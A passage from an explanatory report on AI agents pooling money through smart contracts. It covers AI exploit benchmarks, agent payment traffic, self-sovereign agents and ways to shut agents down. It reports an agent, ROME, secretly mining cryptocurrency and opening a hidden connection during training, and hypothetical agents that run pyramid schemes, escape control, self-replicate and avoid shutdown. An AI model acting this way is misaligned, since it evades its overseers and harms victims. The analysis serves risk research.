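If a common fund needs six of its ten members to approve a payment, an operator that secretly runs six of them controls the money. An assurance contract is less vulnerable to false identities, because an operator that makes six pledges has to pay six times. Requiring a separate deposit for each identity has a similar effect. Rules based on the amount of money committed generally resist false identities better than rules based on the number of members, but they also give rich agents more influence.

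Several proposed standards would give agents a recognized identity. ERC-8004 registers each agent with a token that points to a description of it. It also keeps records of the agent's reputation and of any checks on it. ERC-8126 adds verification and a risk score from 0 to 100. Xia and colleagues count 13 Ethereum standards written directly for AI agents, only two of which are final. Suzuki objects that ERC-8004's description is separate from the computation it describes. An operator could therefore keep a respected agent's entry and replace the model behind it.

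Another proposal, the personhood credential, certifies that a real human is behind an account. A group could admit one agent per credential, so an operator with a thousand agents would still have one vote. But membership would again depend on people, and an agent trying to act without its operator would have to borrow or buy someone's credential to join.

Copies of an agent cause the opposite problem, because several agents can look like one. In Suzuki's experiment, networks with the same key remained identical, while networks with different keys diverged. But copies of a language-model agent that share a key can behave differently and still produce the same valid signature. The ledger stops them from spending the same deposit twice, but two copies can still promise the same week of off-chain work to different clients.

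A signature proves only that somebody had the key. Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025) warn in *SoK: Security and Privacy of AI Agents for Blockchain* that access to private keys makes agents a target. Splitting the key among several machines helps, because a thief who steals only one part cannot sign.

The operator is harder to guard against. It can often copy the agent's key, and Suzuki accepts that an operator can halt or seize an agent it hosts on a single machine. Even if the key is hidden from the operator, an operator that writes the agent's instructions can tell it to break its promises. In most current arrangements, a partner that relies on an agent's promise therefore has to trust the operator.

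### A pledge that outsiders can read

A public ledger shows a pledge to everybody, not only to the agents that rely on it. This is a nuisance for honest businesses, because competitors can see what they pay and how often. Colluding agents face a greater risk, because customers and investigators may be able to read the record for years. The ledger lists addresses instead of names, but investigators who link an address to an operator can read that address's entire history.

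Agents could store only a hash of the agreement on-chain and keep the text private. But the contract couldn't apply the terms until someone revealed them, and the deposits and addresses would be visible from the start. Zero-knowledge proofs can hide more. Allen and colleagues give the example of Zcash, a cryptocurrency that uses them to show that secret transactions followed the rules. A trusted execution environment can conceal a whole program, including its inputs and outputs, though its users then have to trust the chip. Hiding an agreement also makes it harder to recruit strangers.

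Users have good reason to prefer contracts with published source code, which they can inspect before they pay, but attackers can read it too. In research on AI attacks for the company Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues (2025) found that about 60 percent of 39,000 recently traded tokens on one blockchain had published their source code. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) tests a way of rearranging contracts to make them harder for AI models to analyse. Across 387 cases and three models, the rearrangement cut the share of correct vulnerability reports from 23.5 to 6.6 percent. But it may also confuse an honest agent that wants to read the contract before signing.

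### How well AI agents break contracts

A contract pays out according to its code, even if the code contains a mistake that none of the parties noticed. People can contain or undo the damage from many software faults, but *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) notes that an attack on a smart contract often causes an immediate and irreversible loss. Researchers have therefore begun to measure how well AI agents find and exploit such mistakes.

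Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench, a collection of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. They also tested two models on new contracts with no known flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues later ran an updated version with more recent cases (*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, 2026). The models' attacks all took place on simulated copies of blockchains, so nobody lost money.

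| Test | Contracts | Exploited | Simulated takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten models, known cases from 2020 to 2025 | 405 | 207 | $550.1 million |
| Best three models, cases after their training data ended | 34 | 19 | $4.6 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, new contracts with no known flaws | 2,849 | 2 | $3,694 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, cases from 2026 | 12 | 12 | $35 million |

The models may have seen public accounts of the older attacks during training, so the first row probably overstates their ability. Mythos Preview's perfect score doesn't have that problem, but the model had eight attempts at each of the 12 contracts, and real attackers had already exploited a flaw in every one. The score doesn't mean that the model can break any given contract. The third row is closest to an attacker's search through ordinary contracts, but its results are from October 2025 and weaker models.

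Xiao and colleagues estimated that the best models' takings doubled every 1.3 months during 2025, and Cheng and colleagues give a doubling time of 0.7 months for Anthropic's models since Claude Opus 4.5. These rates are rough because most of the money comes from a few contracts. In the 34-contract test, two contracts accounted for 92 percent of the total. Xiao and colleagues also found no meaningful link between a contract's complexity and an attacker's takings, which depended mainly on how much money the contract held.

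The same skills can help defenders. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (February 2026) presented a test of attack and defence based on 117 serious flaws. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, the best model exploited 72 percent of the flaws but repaired only 41.5 percent, and the best detection rate was 45.6 percent. OpenZeppelin (2026) argues that the data behind such tests include enough disputed and invalid flaws to change the ranking of the models. The objection is fair, although OpenZeppelin sells contract security and so has a commercial interest.

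A repair also has to leave the contract usable. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 541 real attacks and tests repairs by replaying the attack and legitimate transactions. The defenders' position has probably improved since February. *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026) concludes that by November 2026, AI agents had found, confirmed and repaired flaws in real-world software without human help.

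Most stolen money is lost through people and keys. Xakep reports that decentralised financial services lost at least 1.3 billion dollars in the first eight months of 2026, and that leaked keys and administrator access overtook flaws in contract code as the main cause for the first time. Forbes BiH's *Hakeri tokom ove godine ukrali 8,7 milijardi dolara u kriptovalutama* (2026) cites the analysis company TRM Labs, which counts 8.7 billion dollars stolen across the whole cryptocurrency industry in 2026, more than 6.3 billion of it in one attack on the exchange Binance in October. TRM Labs attributes 100 thefts since 2022 to North Korea. Only 13 of them used flaws in code, and those brought in about 1 percent of the money.

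### A fund held by rival agents

Suppose ten rival agents each put 1,000 dollars into a common fund run by a smart contract. An agent that finds a flaw in the contract's code can report it and keep its 1,000-dollar share, or exploit it and take all 10,000. The fund survives if every agent reports the flaws it finds, but each agent does better by stealing unless it expects to be caught or values future dealings with the others. The contract was supposed to protect the agents from being cheated by one another, and a flaw in its code gives them a reason to cheat again.

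A reward for reporting flaws does little good unless theft is risky. If theft is certain to succeed and the reward comes out of the fund, the finder will prefer to report only if the reward is the entire fund of 10,000. If an attempted theft fails half the time and the thief then loses its share, a reward of about 4,450 is enough. The group can create that risk by, for example, delaying large payments so that other members have time to object.

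In the test on new contracts, GPT-5 cost an average of 1.22 dollars per contract, so all ten members could check the code for flaws before paying in, for about 12 dollars in total. This is a sensible precaution, but it also gives each of them a chance to find a flaw and say nothing. Outsiders would also be looking for flaws. Xiao and colleagues report that four days after their agent found one of its two new flaws, a real attacker discovered it independently and took about 1,000 dollars. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money exposed by the other flaw and returned it to its owners.

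When members find a flaw, someone must be able to repair the contract or move the money, and whoever has that power could also steal the money. In April 2026, attackers took $285 million from the trading service Drift without touching its code. According to Xakep, a 2024 audit had identified the mechanism they used but rated the risk as minor because only an administrator could operate it. Two years later, the attackers had obtained an administrator's powers. Rival agents could require several members to approve every repair, but then a member that had found the flaw could delay the vote while it prepared a theft.

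Schneier (2025), in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, calls smart contracts a bad idea because "a human process is actually a security feature". A person who saw the whole fund leaving for an unknown address might well stop the payment. But that person would be a trusted third party, which the agents had wanted to avoid, and rivals may not agree on whom to appoint.

The members could also keep less money in the contract. In the test on new contracts, about one in 1,400 had a flaw that the models could exploit. At that rate, a search costing 1.22 dollars pays off on average only if the contract holds more than about 1,700 dollars. If one contract in a hundred had such a flaw, perhaps because the agents had written their own in a hurry, the threshold would fall to 122 dollars. But the balance includes the deposits that keep members honest, so a group that keeps it low can secure only small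 promises.

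## Can AI agents earn, hold and pool money of their own?

Software can already hold money, because using a wallet takes only a private key. Earning enough to cover its own costs is much harder, and in the best-known cases the money came from people. This limits what agents can do through contracts, because an agent needs money it can commit in order to post a deposit or pay into a common fund.

### Wallets and payment standards

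A typical agent with a wallet can pay, lend or swap tokens without anyone approving each transaction. In most deployments, though, the operator sets spending limits and a list of permitted actions beforehand, as Wu explains in *Where AI meets blockchain* (2026), an analysis for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. These limits matter because nobody can reverse a mistaken payment.

Most agents pay in stablecoins. Wu also cites an experiment by the Bitcoin Policy Institute in which 36 language models made a total of 9,000 open-ended decisions about money. The models chose stablecoins for payments 53 percent of the time and bitcoin for long-term savings 79 percent of the time. The institute has a stake in the second result. If agents did save in bitcoin, no issuer could freeze their savings.

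Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026), a law firm's summary of an industry meeting, lists four major payment standards that appeared within a year. Two of them differ in whether they tie a purchase to a person who authorised it. Under AP2, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user signs a record of what the agent may buy, and the merchant can check that record before accepting a card or a stablecoin. x402 requires only that the payer have a wallet, so it works just as well when no person has authorised the purchase.

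The other two are ACP, which OpenAI and Stripe developed for shopping through a chatbot, and MPP, a standard from Stripe and Tempo for payments between machines. This ACP is different from the Agent Commerce Protocol, the escrow system. Card companies also want to handle agents' payments. *Agentic Payments from the Ground Up*, which Visa commissioned, argues that stablecoins suit tiny payments between machines but that many tasks will use both stablecoins and cards.

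ERC-8004, the proposed register of agents, does not move money, but each agent's entry includes an address where customers can send payment. This is initially the address of the agent's owner, who needs a signature from the new wallet to change it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* counted more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains between January and 13 May 2026. Only 3 percent of those on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid description and at least one live service, or roughly 12,000 agents in total. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a self-published tracker, had counted about 1.68 million registrations by autumn 2026, of which 12 percent had a readable description.

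### How much of the traffic is genuine?

TRM Labs' *Who's actually paying?* counts 198.9 million x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025, worth about 52.7 million dollars in total, or an average of about 26 cents each. This count may also overstate real payments, because the facilitator covers the gas fees and an operator can therefore pass the same dollar between its own wallets almost for free.

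Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, tried to separate real purchases from this kind of traffic. They studied 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, over the 280 days to 23 June 2026. The usual signs of fake trading were little help because real agents also pay automatically, in tiny identical amounts, and often from wallets that one company has funded. So Ling and colleagues checked whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's group of wallets.

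| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group | 21% | 54% |
| Internal: payer and seller belong to one linked group | 64% | 17% |
| Unattributed: the money reaches someone outside any known group | 15% | 29% |

Payments to one operator, lnpay, are an example of this internal traffic. A single funder gave 337 wallets 40 or 50 dollars each, and they made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's collecting address. Of the 415,765 dollars that arrived there, 98 percent went back to the funder. Internal payments are not evidence of independent buyers, but Ling and colleagues don't call them all fake, since a company that manages wallets for many customers could produce a similar pattern.

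The genuine total is between 187,861 dollars, the amount that demonstrably reached an advertised service from outside its group, and 20.3 million dollars, the amount that cannot be proven fictitious. The lower figure leaves out unadvertised private services, and the upper figure includes all internal traffic. Even the upper figure is less than half the headline value.

Sellers earn little, which suggests that demand is low. About 25,000 advertised services on Base led to only 811 payment addresses. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment, and their median lifetime income was 3.96 dollars. Even a genuine payment may not come from an AI agent, because an ordinary script leaves the same trace. ASPERN could match only 584 of 39,843 paying addresses to a named agent.

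### What a wallet does and doesn't change

Companies that sell agent wallets often claim that a wallet lets an agent earn, spend and survive independently. Allen and colleagues object that the claim confuses three different abilities:

- Intelligence autonomy is the ability to act on one's own perception, learning and experience instead of following fixed rules.
- Execution autonomy is the ability to keep running when an administrator or attacker tries to tamper with a program, censor it or shut it down.
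- Automation is the ability to make payments without a person approving each one.

A wallet gives an agent automation, which ordinary financial services can also provide if someone opens an account and gives the agent access. It doesn't add to the agent's intelligence autonomy, of which today's agents already have a good deal. Nor does it provide execution autonomy, since an administrator can still switch off the server the agent runs on.

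Allen and colleagues accept the narrower claim that a blockchain can treat an agent's payment like anyone else's and make it hard to block, which is useful when a bank or payment company might refuse it. But using this payment system doesn't make the agent itself hard to stop. If an agent locks 1,000 dollars in a contract and its operator then switches it off, the contract will still pay out by its rules, perhaps to an address that nobody uses any more.

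### Agents that invest other people's money

Trading seems like a natural way for an agent to earn money, because it needs no customers. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) examined how far trading agents had progressed by late 2025. Their affiliations include IC3, an academic initiative for blockchain research, and the investment firm Pantera Capital. They found 1,035 investment agents of some kind among more than 1,900 cryptocurrency projects that described themselves as using AI, and studied ten prominent ones more closely.

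Of the ten projects, only three actively traded pooled money. Two followed passive strategies, such as moving deposits to wherever they earned the most interest, and five gave advice or simulated trades. Four of the ten had public wallet addresses, but Yu and colleagues could not tell whether software had started a transaction or a person had signed it by hand. They conclude that many of the projects offered no clear evidence of autonomous trading. They based this conclusion on the ten projects, which they picked for size and variety, rather than on all 1,900.

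In interviews, the team behind ElizaOS, a popular framework for building AI agents, said that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. The team at Virtuals Protocol, a platform where more than 17,000 agents had launched, said that few were advanced enough to execute trades by themselves.

Yu and colleagues also traced who made money from 11 agent projects on the Solana blockchain. Each project had a treasury that made investments and a token that the public could buy. By the end of February 2026, the treasuries were up $34.3 million on paper, while the 925,323 wallets that had held the tokens were down $191.7 million in total. Among the wallets that made a profit, the top 1 percent took 81 percent of the gains. Buying an agent's token didn't reliably give the buyer a share of what the agent earned.

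These treasuries are the closest thing to a pool of money run by agents, but people supplied the money. The largest, belonging to ai16z (later renamed Eliza), peaked at $23 million and had about $139,000 under management at the end of November 2025.

### Who held the key, and who gained?

Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, became famous for promoting a joke token called GOAT. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, looked after the wallet. Yu and colleagues found no public address that would let outsiders check who executed its trades. In February 2026, holders of the chatbot's token were collectively 24.1 million dollars ahead, but 54 percent of them had lost money, and the treasury had made a loss.

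According to press reports from March 2025, an intruder got into the developers' control panel for AIXBT, an agent that posts investment tips, and had the agent send away about 55 ether, then worth roughly 100,000 dollars. The intruder didn't need the private key, because the panel could trigger transfers from the wallet.

The developer of Lobstar Wilde, a trading agent, gave it a wallet it could use freely. According to press reports from February 2026, a stranger asked the agent for a small sum, and it mistakenly sent its whole holding of a token named after it, worth hundreds of thousands of dollars on paper. The stranger gained, though probably much less than that, because selling so many tokens at once pushes down the price. A spending limit would have stopped the transfer.

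In the fourth case, as far as is known, nobody gave the agent a wallet. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba caught an agent called ROME trying to mine cryptocurrency during training. Mining means earning coins by contributing computing power to a blockchain. ROME had also opened a hidden connection from the training system to an outside computer. The researchers said that none of their prompts had asked for either, and they tightened restrictions and changed the training in response.

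Axios doesn't identify a wallet or anyone who gained. Mined coins need an address, and an agent that can run code can generate an address and a key for itself. ROME is therefore the only one of the four with any hint of an agent seeking money without its operator's knowledge. It doesn't show that the agent wanted the money for anything, and the team found out and intervened.

### The case for self-sovereign agents

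*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents could soon pay for their own existence. It defines a self-sovereign agent as a lasting AI system that obtains and spends the resources it needs without ongoing human involvement. The developer still chooses the agent's goal, such as making money, and the agent decides how to pursue it.

Such an agent would run three loops. In the first, it earns money and uses it to pay for its model, its tools and its server. It supports itself when

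*E*[*R*] ≥ *C*(model) + *C*(tools) + *C*(server) + *C*(transactions) + *C*(retries),

where *E*[*R*] is its expected revenue over some period and the terms on the right are its costs over the same period. In the second loop, like the cloud service Buterin imagined in 2014, it spends any surplus on servers for copies of itself. The family of copies survives if new ones appear faster than others shut them down. In the third, the agent changes its methods as markets and rules change, testing each change before it adopts it.

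Parts of the first loop work in existing systems. Agents can control wallets, some model and hosting services accept cryptocurrency, and agents have earned money. Qu and colleagues cite a builder who reported that his agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about 200 dollars within a week. They also cite the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, in which the best agent in 2025 completed only 2.5 percent of the projects to a professional standard. Newer models would probably do better.

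Neither example shows a profit, since neither compares earnings with costs. Qu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for tests that measure both. They also concede that there is limited evidence of agents supporting themselves over long periods.

Qu and colleagues base the second loop on abilities agents already have. Agents can write code, rent servers through software and transfer files, so an agent with money should be able to do all three in sequence. They don't demonstrate an agent doing this with money it earned. For the third loop, they describe reliable self-modification as an open problem, because a change that helps with one task often damages performance on another.

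Their strongest reply to sceptics is that an agent needs to be profitable only some of the time, in one narrow line of work. Falling model prices make that easier, but they also help every competitor, including people who use the same models and don't need to hide. If an agent can write a saleable blog post for a few cents, its customers can write their own for the same price instead of buying it.

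### One agent's monthly budget

An agent would have to earn enough to cover its running costs, which vary widely. Qu and colleagues cite MiniMax's own figure of about one dollar an hour for running its M2.5 model, a cheap model from early 2026, under certain settings. At that price, a month of continuous use, about 730 hours, would cost roughly 730 dollars.

The other entries rest partly on the assumptions that retries add a fifth to the model bill, a small rented server costs 20 dollars, and the agent makes 10,000 data purchases at a tenth of a cent each. For transaction fees, Ling and colleagues estimate that gas for all 136.7 million payments cost about 355,583 dollars, or 0.26 cents per payment.

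| Monthly cost in dollars | One agent | A hundred agents |
|---|---|---|
| Model use | 730 | 73,000 |
| Retries | 146 | 14,600 |
| Server | 20 | 2,000 |
| Data purchases | 10 | 1,000 |
| Transaction fees | 26 | 2,600 |
| Total | 932 | 93,200 |

The model accounts for nearly all the cost. An agent that ran for one hour a day, with the other expenses unchanged, would need about 93 dollars a month. One that ran continuously on a model costing ten dollars an hour would need about 8,800 dollars a month. The fees are more than twice the price of the data, but facilitators now pay them. Buying data a tenth of a cent at a time therefore makes sense for an agent only while facilitators cover the fees, or if the agent pays for many purchases at once.

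If the blog-writing agent kept up its first week's income, it would earn about 867 dollars a month, slightly less than it needs to keep running. A freelance agent with a 2.5 percent success rate would earn an average of 5 dollars per attempt at a 200-dollar job, which would pay for about four hours of work, including retries. Its customers would also have to accept 39 failures for every success. An agent funded by investments that return 5 percent a year would need about 224,000 dollars of capital.

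The x402 market could not yet support many such agents. If sellers on Base spent all their genuine revenue on running costs, they could keep about 22 agents running continuously by Ling and colleagues' lower estimate, or about 2,400 by the upper one.

Even a profitable agent would copy itself slowly. Suppose it has 100 dollars left over each month and gives each copy enough money for its first month. It would then need a little over nine months to pay for one copy, so the number of agents would grow only if they lasted longer than that on average. The copies would also compete for the same customers, which would reduce each agent's surplus.

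### What could a hundred agents buy together?

If a hundred agents each had 100 dollars to spare every month and paid it into a common fund, the fund would receive 10,000 dollars each time.

Insurance would be one sensible use for it. An agent on its own needs 932 dollars in reserve to be sure of surviving one month without income. If each of the hundred agents has a one-in-ten chance of earning nothing in a given month, and the failures are independent, 16 or fewer will fail in about 98 months out of 100. A shared reserve of 14,912 dollars, or about 149 dollars per agent, covers 16 failures. But agents that run the same model and serve the same market could easily all fail at once, and the reserve would then cover fewer than one in five. A contract also can't detect whether an agent that reports no income is hiding some.

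The fund could also use an assurance contract to collect money for things that no member could afford alone, such as a large data set. It could hire people for physical work through sites such as RentAHuman, which Qu and colleagues mention. A more ambitious group might want to train its own model. Wu describes how more than 70 independent operators trained Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, over the Bittensor network in early 2026. Those operators were not AI agents, and the network relies heavily on newly issued tokens to reward participants. Its leading sub-network paid out 20 to 40 times as much in rewards as it earned from customers.

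Some purchases would harm outsiders. In the security tests, GPT-5 cost 1.22 dollars per smart contract searched. At that price, one month's income would pay for searching about 8,200 contracts, and at the rate in those tests, the search would find about six exploitable flaws. Spending money this way might earn more than honest work does, and Qu and colleagues warn that an agent built to maximise revenue could drift into crime for that reason.

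A pool could also start with capital instead of wages. At a 5 percent return, it would need about 22 million dollars to support all hundred agents, slightly less than ai16z's treasury held at its peak. The 139,000 dollars ai16z had under management in November 2025 would have supported them for about six weeks.

### Who would own the pool?

A private key gives control over money, but a thief can have one too, so control doesn't prove ownership. Legal systems don't recognise AI software as a legal actor, as Qu and colleagues note, so an agent can hardly own property. If the operators are known, the money in a shared fund would therefore normally belong to them, in the shares they agreed.

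If the operators had made no agreement, a court might treat them as partners, each liable for the fund's debts. US courts have already let claims of this kind proceed against participants in DAOs. An operator could therefore be responsible for a fund that its agent had joined without asking. The operators could limit the risk by forming a company to own the fund, but then people would again be in charge of it.

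When the agents are copies of a single agent, the developer may have arranged to be paid. Qu and colleagues describe three options. The copies can each keep their own wallet, all share one wallet with the developer, or keep their own wallets and pay the developer part of any surplus as a tax. Qu and colleagues expect the shared and taxed versions to appear first because developers profit from them. With a shared wallet, the developer can also stop the copies from spending by withdrawing the money.

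Current technical standards treat the agent itself as property. An ERC-8004 entry is a token that its owner can sell, and the sale clears the agent's payment address so that the new owner can set another. On Virtuals Protocol, the token that represents an agent also serves as its wallet, so whoever owns the token controls the money inside, and selling the token transfers anything the agent has saved.

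The hardest cases involve agents with no known operator. Wu points out that existing rules can assign responsibility when a company deploys an agent, but are hard to apply to anonymous developers whose agents run on decentralised infrastructure. The money in such an agent's wallet may legally belong to someone nobody can identify.

Qu and colleagues consider giving these agents a limited legal status, similar to a company's, so that courts could fine them or require them to carry insurance. But people could then leave an agent to answer for harm they had caused. Qu and colleagues therefore prefer to let courts freeze or seize an agent's funds while keeping the people who deploy it or profit from it liable.

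## Who can stop such an arrangement once it is running?

Qu and colleagues want courts to be able to freeze an agent's funds, but a freeze order works only if someone can carry it out. No bank holds the money in a smart contract, and in most cases nobody can change the contract's code. But a running arrangement also depends on servers, tokens, exchanges and the blockchain itself, and people have some control over each of these.

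### The argument that agents would be hard to stop

Marino and Juels make the most detailed case for worry, in a paper from 2025 that they revised in 2026. They start from four properties of blockchains:

- Sovereignty. Ordinary money passes through banks, which can monitor, block or freeze it. Blockchain payments need no such institution.
- Immutability. Once the network has accepted a payment or a contract, nobody can normally reverse or edit it.
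- Pseudonymity. The ledger shows addresses instead of names.
- Trustless transactions. Buyer and seller can rely on the code, so they don't have to trust each other or a court.

Honest users value these properties too. But some agents make mistakes, pursue the wrong goals or work for criminals. According to Marino and Juels, the same properties give these agents three new routes to harm: autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. In their main example, an operator tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent launches a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones.

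Autonomy here means other people can't easily stop or undo what the agent does. Nobody can delete the pyramid contract, and the agent can keep collecting the proceeds and spend them on other harmful projects. Even if somebody switches the agent off, the contract stays on the blockchain and can take money from new victims.

Anonymity makes the agent hard to find. Investigators can see the contract and every payment into it without learning who wrote it, so they don't know which agent to switch off, or whether the author was an agent at all. They also can't tell how many other agents are running similar schemes, which makes it hard to decide how strict the countermeasures should be.

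Because smart contracts run automatically, they make it easier to recruit helpers. In the example, the agent bets its takings on the deaths of politicians and then publishes a contract that offers a reward for killing them. A criminal who would never trust a stranger's promise might trust the contract, and the offer could outlast the agent. Other helpers may be innocent, such as a company that rents out computers without knowing who its customer is.

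This part of the example is less convincing than the pyramid scheme, because a reward for a crime depends on an oracle to report that the crime took place, while the scheme's payments all happen on-chain. Allen and colleagues suggest that oracles that use AI models should refuse dangerous-looking requests. The model would need access to the contract behind a request to judge it, and it would still sometimes reject honest requests and miss real abuse.

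Marino and Juels accept that critics could reasonably expect AI mistakes and misalignment to be less serious, or easier to fix, than many researchers fear. A critic could also argue that AI agents would just be committing familiar blockchain crimes. Marino and Juels reply that agents can operate on a much larger scale than people and can adopt intermediate goals, such as getting money, that nobody gave them.

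The main objection here is that the four properties have gaps. Exchanges can identify customers, stablecoin companies can freeze tokens, and a public ledger helps investigators. Some contracts have a built-in emergency exit, and Ethereum's users have rewritten the ledger at least once. Marino and Juels concede that such gaps make the harms milder, and many of their proposed defences rely on these gaps. How hard an arrangement is to stop therefore depends on how well these controls work in practice.

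### Switching off the agent

An operator can stop its agent or change its instructions, and the company that hosts the agent can close the account. The team training ROME could intervene when the agent mined cryptocurrency because the team noticed the mining and controlled the training system.

Operators can keep the ability to stop an agent even when nobody can change its on-chain rules. On 2 August 2026, Suzuki permanently gave up the ability to change the blockchain programs that governed the experimental agent described earlier. For each step, the agent still needed a working blockchain, money in its wallet, a computer to produce its proofs and a signed report about its environment. The operator ran the computer and held the key that signed the reports, so it could have stopped the agent by shutting down the computer or refusing to sign.

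Switching off enough agents can stop a group from acting, though it doesn't release their deposits. The ten-member common fund needs six approvals to make a payment, so five operators can block payments by switching off their agents. The money then stays where it is unless the code provides another way out. Switching off one agent would achieve little, because the other nine could still approve payments. Operators who profit from an arrangement have no reason to switch off their agents.

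### Freezing the money

Circle, which issues USDC, and Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, can freeze their tokens and do so when sanctions authorities ask, according to Allen and colleagues. In August 2022 the US government imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a "mixer" that obscures where cryptocurrency came from. Circle then froze about $75,000 of USDC at the service's addresses. Nobody could move those tokens, but Tornado Cash continued to handle ether, which has no issuer to freeze it.

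A group of agents that keeps its deposits in USDC would be more vulnerable. If Circle froze the contract's address, the contract could neither return the deposits nor confiscate them, so members would lose nothing more by breaking their promises. A freeze could also hurt honest users. The Agent Commerce Protocol keeps the money for all its jobs in one escrow contract, so freezing it over one criminal job would hold up payment for all the others.

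Exchanges, where people swap tokens for ordinary money, usually have to check their customers' identities. In March 2022, thieves took roughly 600 million dollars from Ronin, a blockchain built for an online game. The following month, Changpeng Zhao, then head of Binance, announced that the exchange had recovered 5.8 million dollars of the stolen money from 86 accounts. That was about 1 percent of the total, because an exchange can hold back only the money that reaches it. Marino and Juels expect this control to weaken as stablecoins spread, since people who can spend tokens directly have less need to exchange them.

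### Blocking or rewriting the ledger

In May 2025, thieves took about 223 million dollars from Cetus, a trading service on the Sui blockchain. The operators of Sui's validators, the computers that propose and approve new blocks, agreed to ignore all transactions from the thieves' addresses. This froze about 162 million dollars, and a later network vote approved returning it. The thieves had already moved the remaining 60 million or so to Ethereum, where Sui's validators could not freeze it.

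Sui had only about a hundred validators, which made it easier for them to agree. Ethereum has far more, and if only some of them refuse a transaction, they merely delay it. If three quarters of blocks independently leave the transaction out, it waits four blocks on average, or about 48 seconds. To keep it out permanently, a large majority of validators would have to reject every block that contained it.

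The users of a blockchain can go further and change the ledger itself. Ethereum's users did this after the theft from The DAO, the investment fund that Buterin saw as a warning. In June 2016, somebody exploited a flaw in the fund's code to move about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than 50 million dollars, into a separate account. The DAO's rules kept the thief from withdrawing the money for about four weeks. Meanwhile, Ethereum's developers wrote software that would transfer the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Most of the network switched to this software on 20 July, and the investors got their ether back.

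A minority refused to switch because they believed nobody should alter the ledger. They kept using the old version, now known as Ethereum Classic, on which the thief kept the stolen tokens. This kind of split is called a hard fork.

A rescue like this needs an emergency that affects a large part of the network. The DAO had held about one seventh of all ether. In November 2017, an accident locked about 514,000 ether in wallets made by the company Parity, and Ethereum's users declined to change the ledger again. They would be even less likely to do so for a few thousand dollars in a fund run by misbehaving agents.

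Stopping a contract is much simpler when it gives named people the power to intervene. Allen and colleagues note that trusted signers often manage a DAO's treasury, and that many DAOs have a security council that can overturn votes. A court can give orders to these people. Agents that wrote their own contract could leave out such powers, but then nobody could fix a bug in it either.

### What would make an agent unstoppable?

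Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that nobody can shut down. These agents might also have wallets, social media accounts and other tools. Someone could release one deliberately, or an agent built for ordinary work could escape its restricted environment and copy itself.

Such an arrangement would first need to work for long periods without help. Allen and colleagues cite METR, which measures AI capabilities, as finding that the length of tasks agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of acceleration. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

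The agent would also need to copy itself to computers outside its operator's control. In research that Allen and colleagues cite, existing models created a separate running copy of themselves on the same machine. They also managed many of the steps needed to copy themselves to outside computers, such as renting a server, but not the whole process. They had particular trouble with identity checks. A wallet would help such an agent pay for a server, but it would not help it pass a check that requires a real person's identity.

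There may be no single host that can shut an agent down. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between ElizaOS and the blockchain network Oasis that lets developers run agents across a network of trusted execution environments, which reduces an agent's dependence on any one machine. The agent would still need access to a capable model and enough income to pay its bills, and few agents seem to earn that much.

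Allen and colleagues think the necessary abilities are emerging quickly and that the harm could be severe, even if the agent began with a harmless purpose. They cite instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to take the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. They leave open who could detect and stop such an agent when no single party has the authority to intervene.

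### Can a government ban a contract?

The Tornado Cash sanctions tested whether a government could ban software that nobody controls. OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, blacklisted the cryptocurrency mixer in August 2022. According to Fidelity's *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*, OFAC had concluded that the mixer helped launder the proceeds of cybercrime, including more than $455 million stolen by the North Korean group Lazarus. Six users sued, with financial backing from Coinbase.

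In November 2024, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled that OFAC had exceeded its authority. The sanctions law allowed OFAC to block foreign property, but the court held that the service's immutable contracts were not property because nobody could own or control them. A lower court had compared smart contracts to vending machines, as Szabo did in 1996. The Fifth Circuit rejected the comparison because a vending machine has an owner, as Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) explains. The court also held that the contracts were not a service, since a service involves human effort. According to Steptoe's *In Significant Win for Digital Asset Industry, the Fifth Circuit Invalidates Sanctions*, the court saw them as closer to a tool that someone might use to provide a service.

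The Treasury did not appeal. It removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025 and argued that this made the case moot. The users insisted on a judgment, and in April the trial court declared the sanctions unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing them.

Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* notes that the ruling protects immutable smart contracts but not ones that somebody can still change, and that the court never decided whether Tornado Cash itself could count as an entity subject to sanctions. Congress could also rewrite the law to cover such software, which the court suggested, according to K2 Integrity's *The Tornado Cash Delisting and Sanctions Compliance Implications for Crypto*.

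This particular law may therefore not apply to an immutable contract among AI agents, at least in the states the Fifth Circuit covers. The ruling gives no immunity to the people who run the agents. Even while the sanctions were in force, they discouraged people from using the contracts but could not remove the contracts from the blockchain.

### Who is liable for what a contract does?

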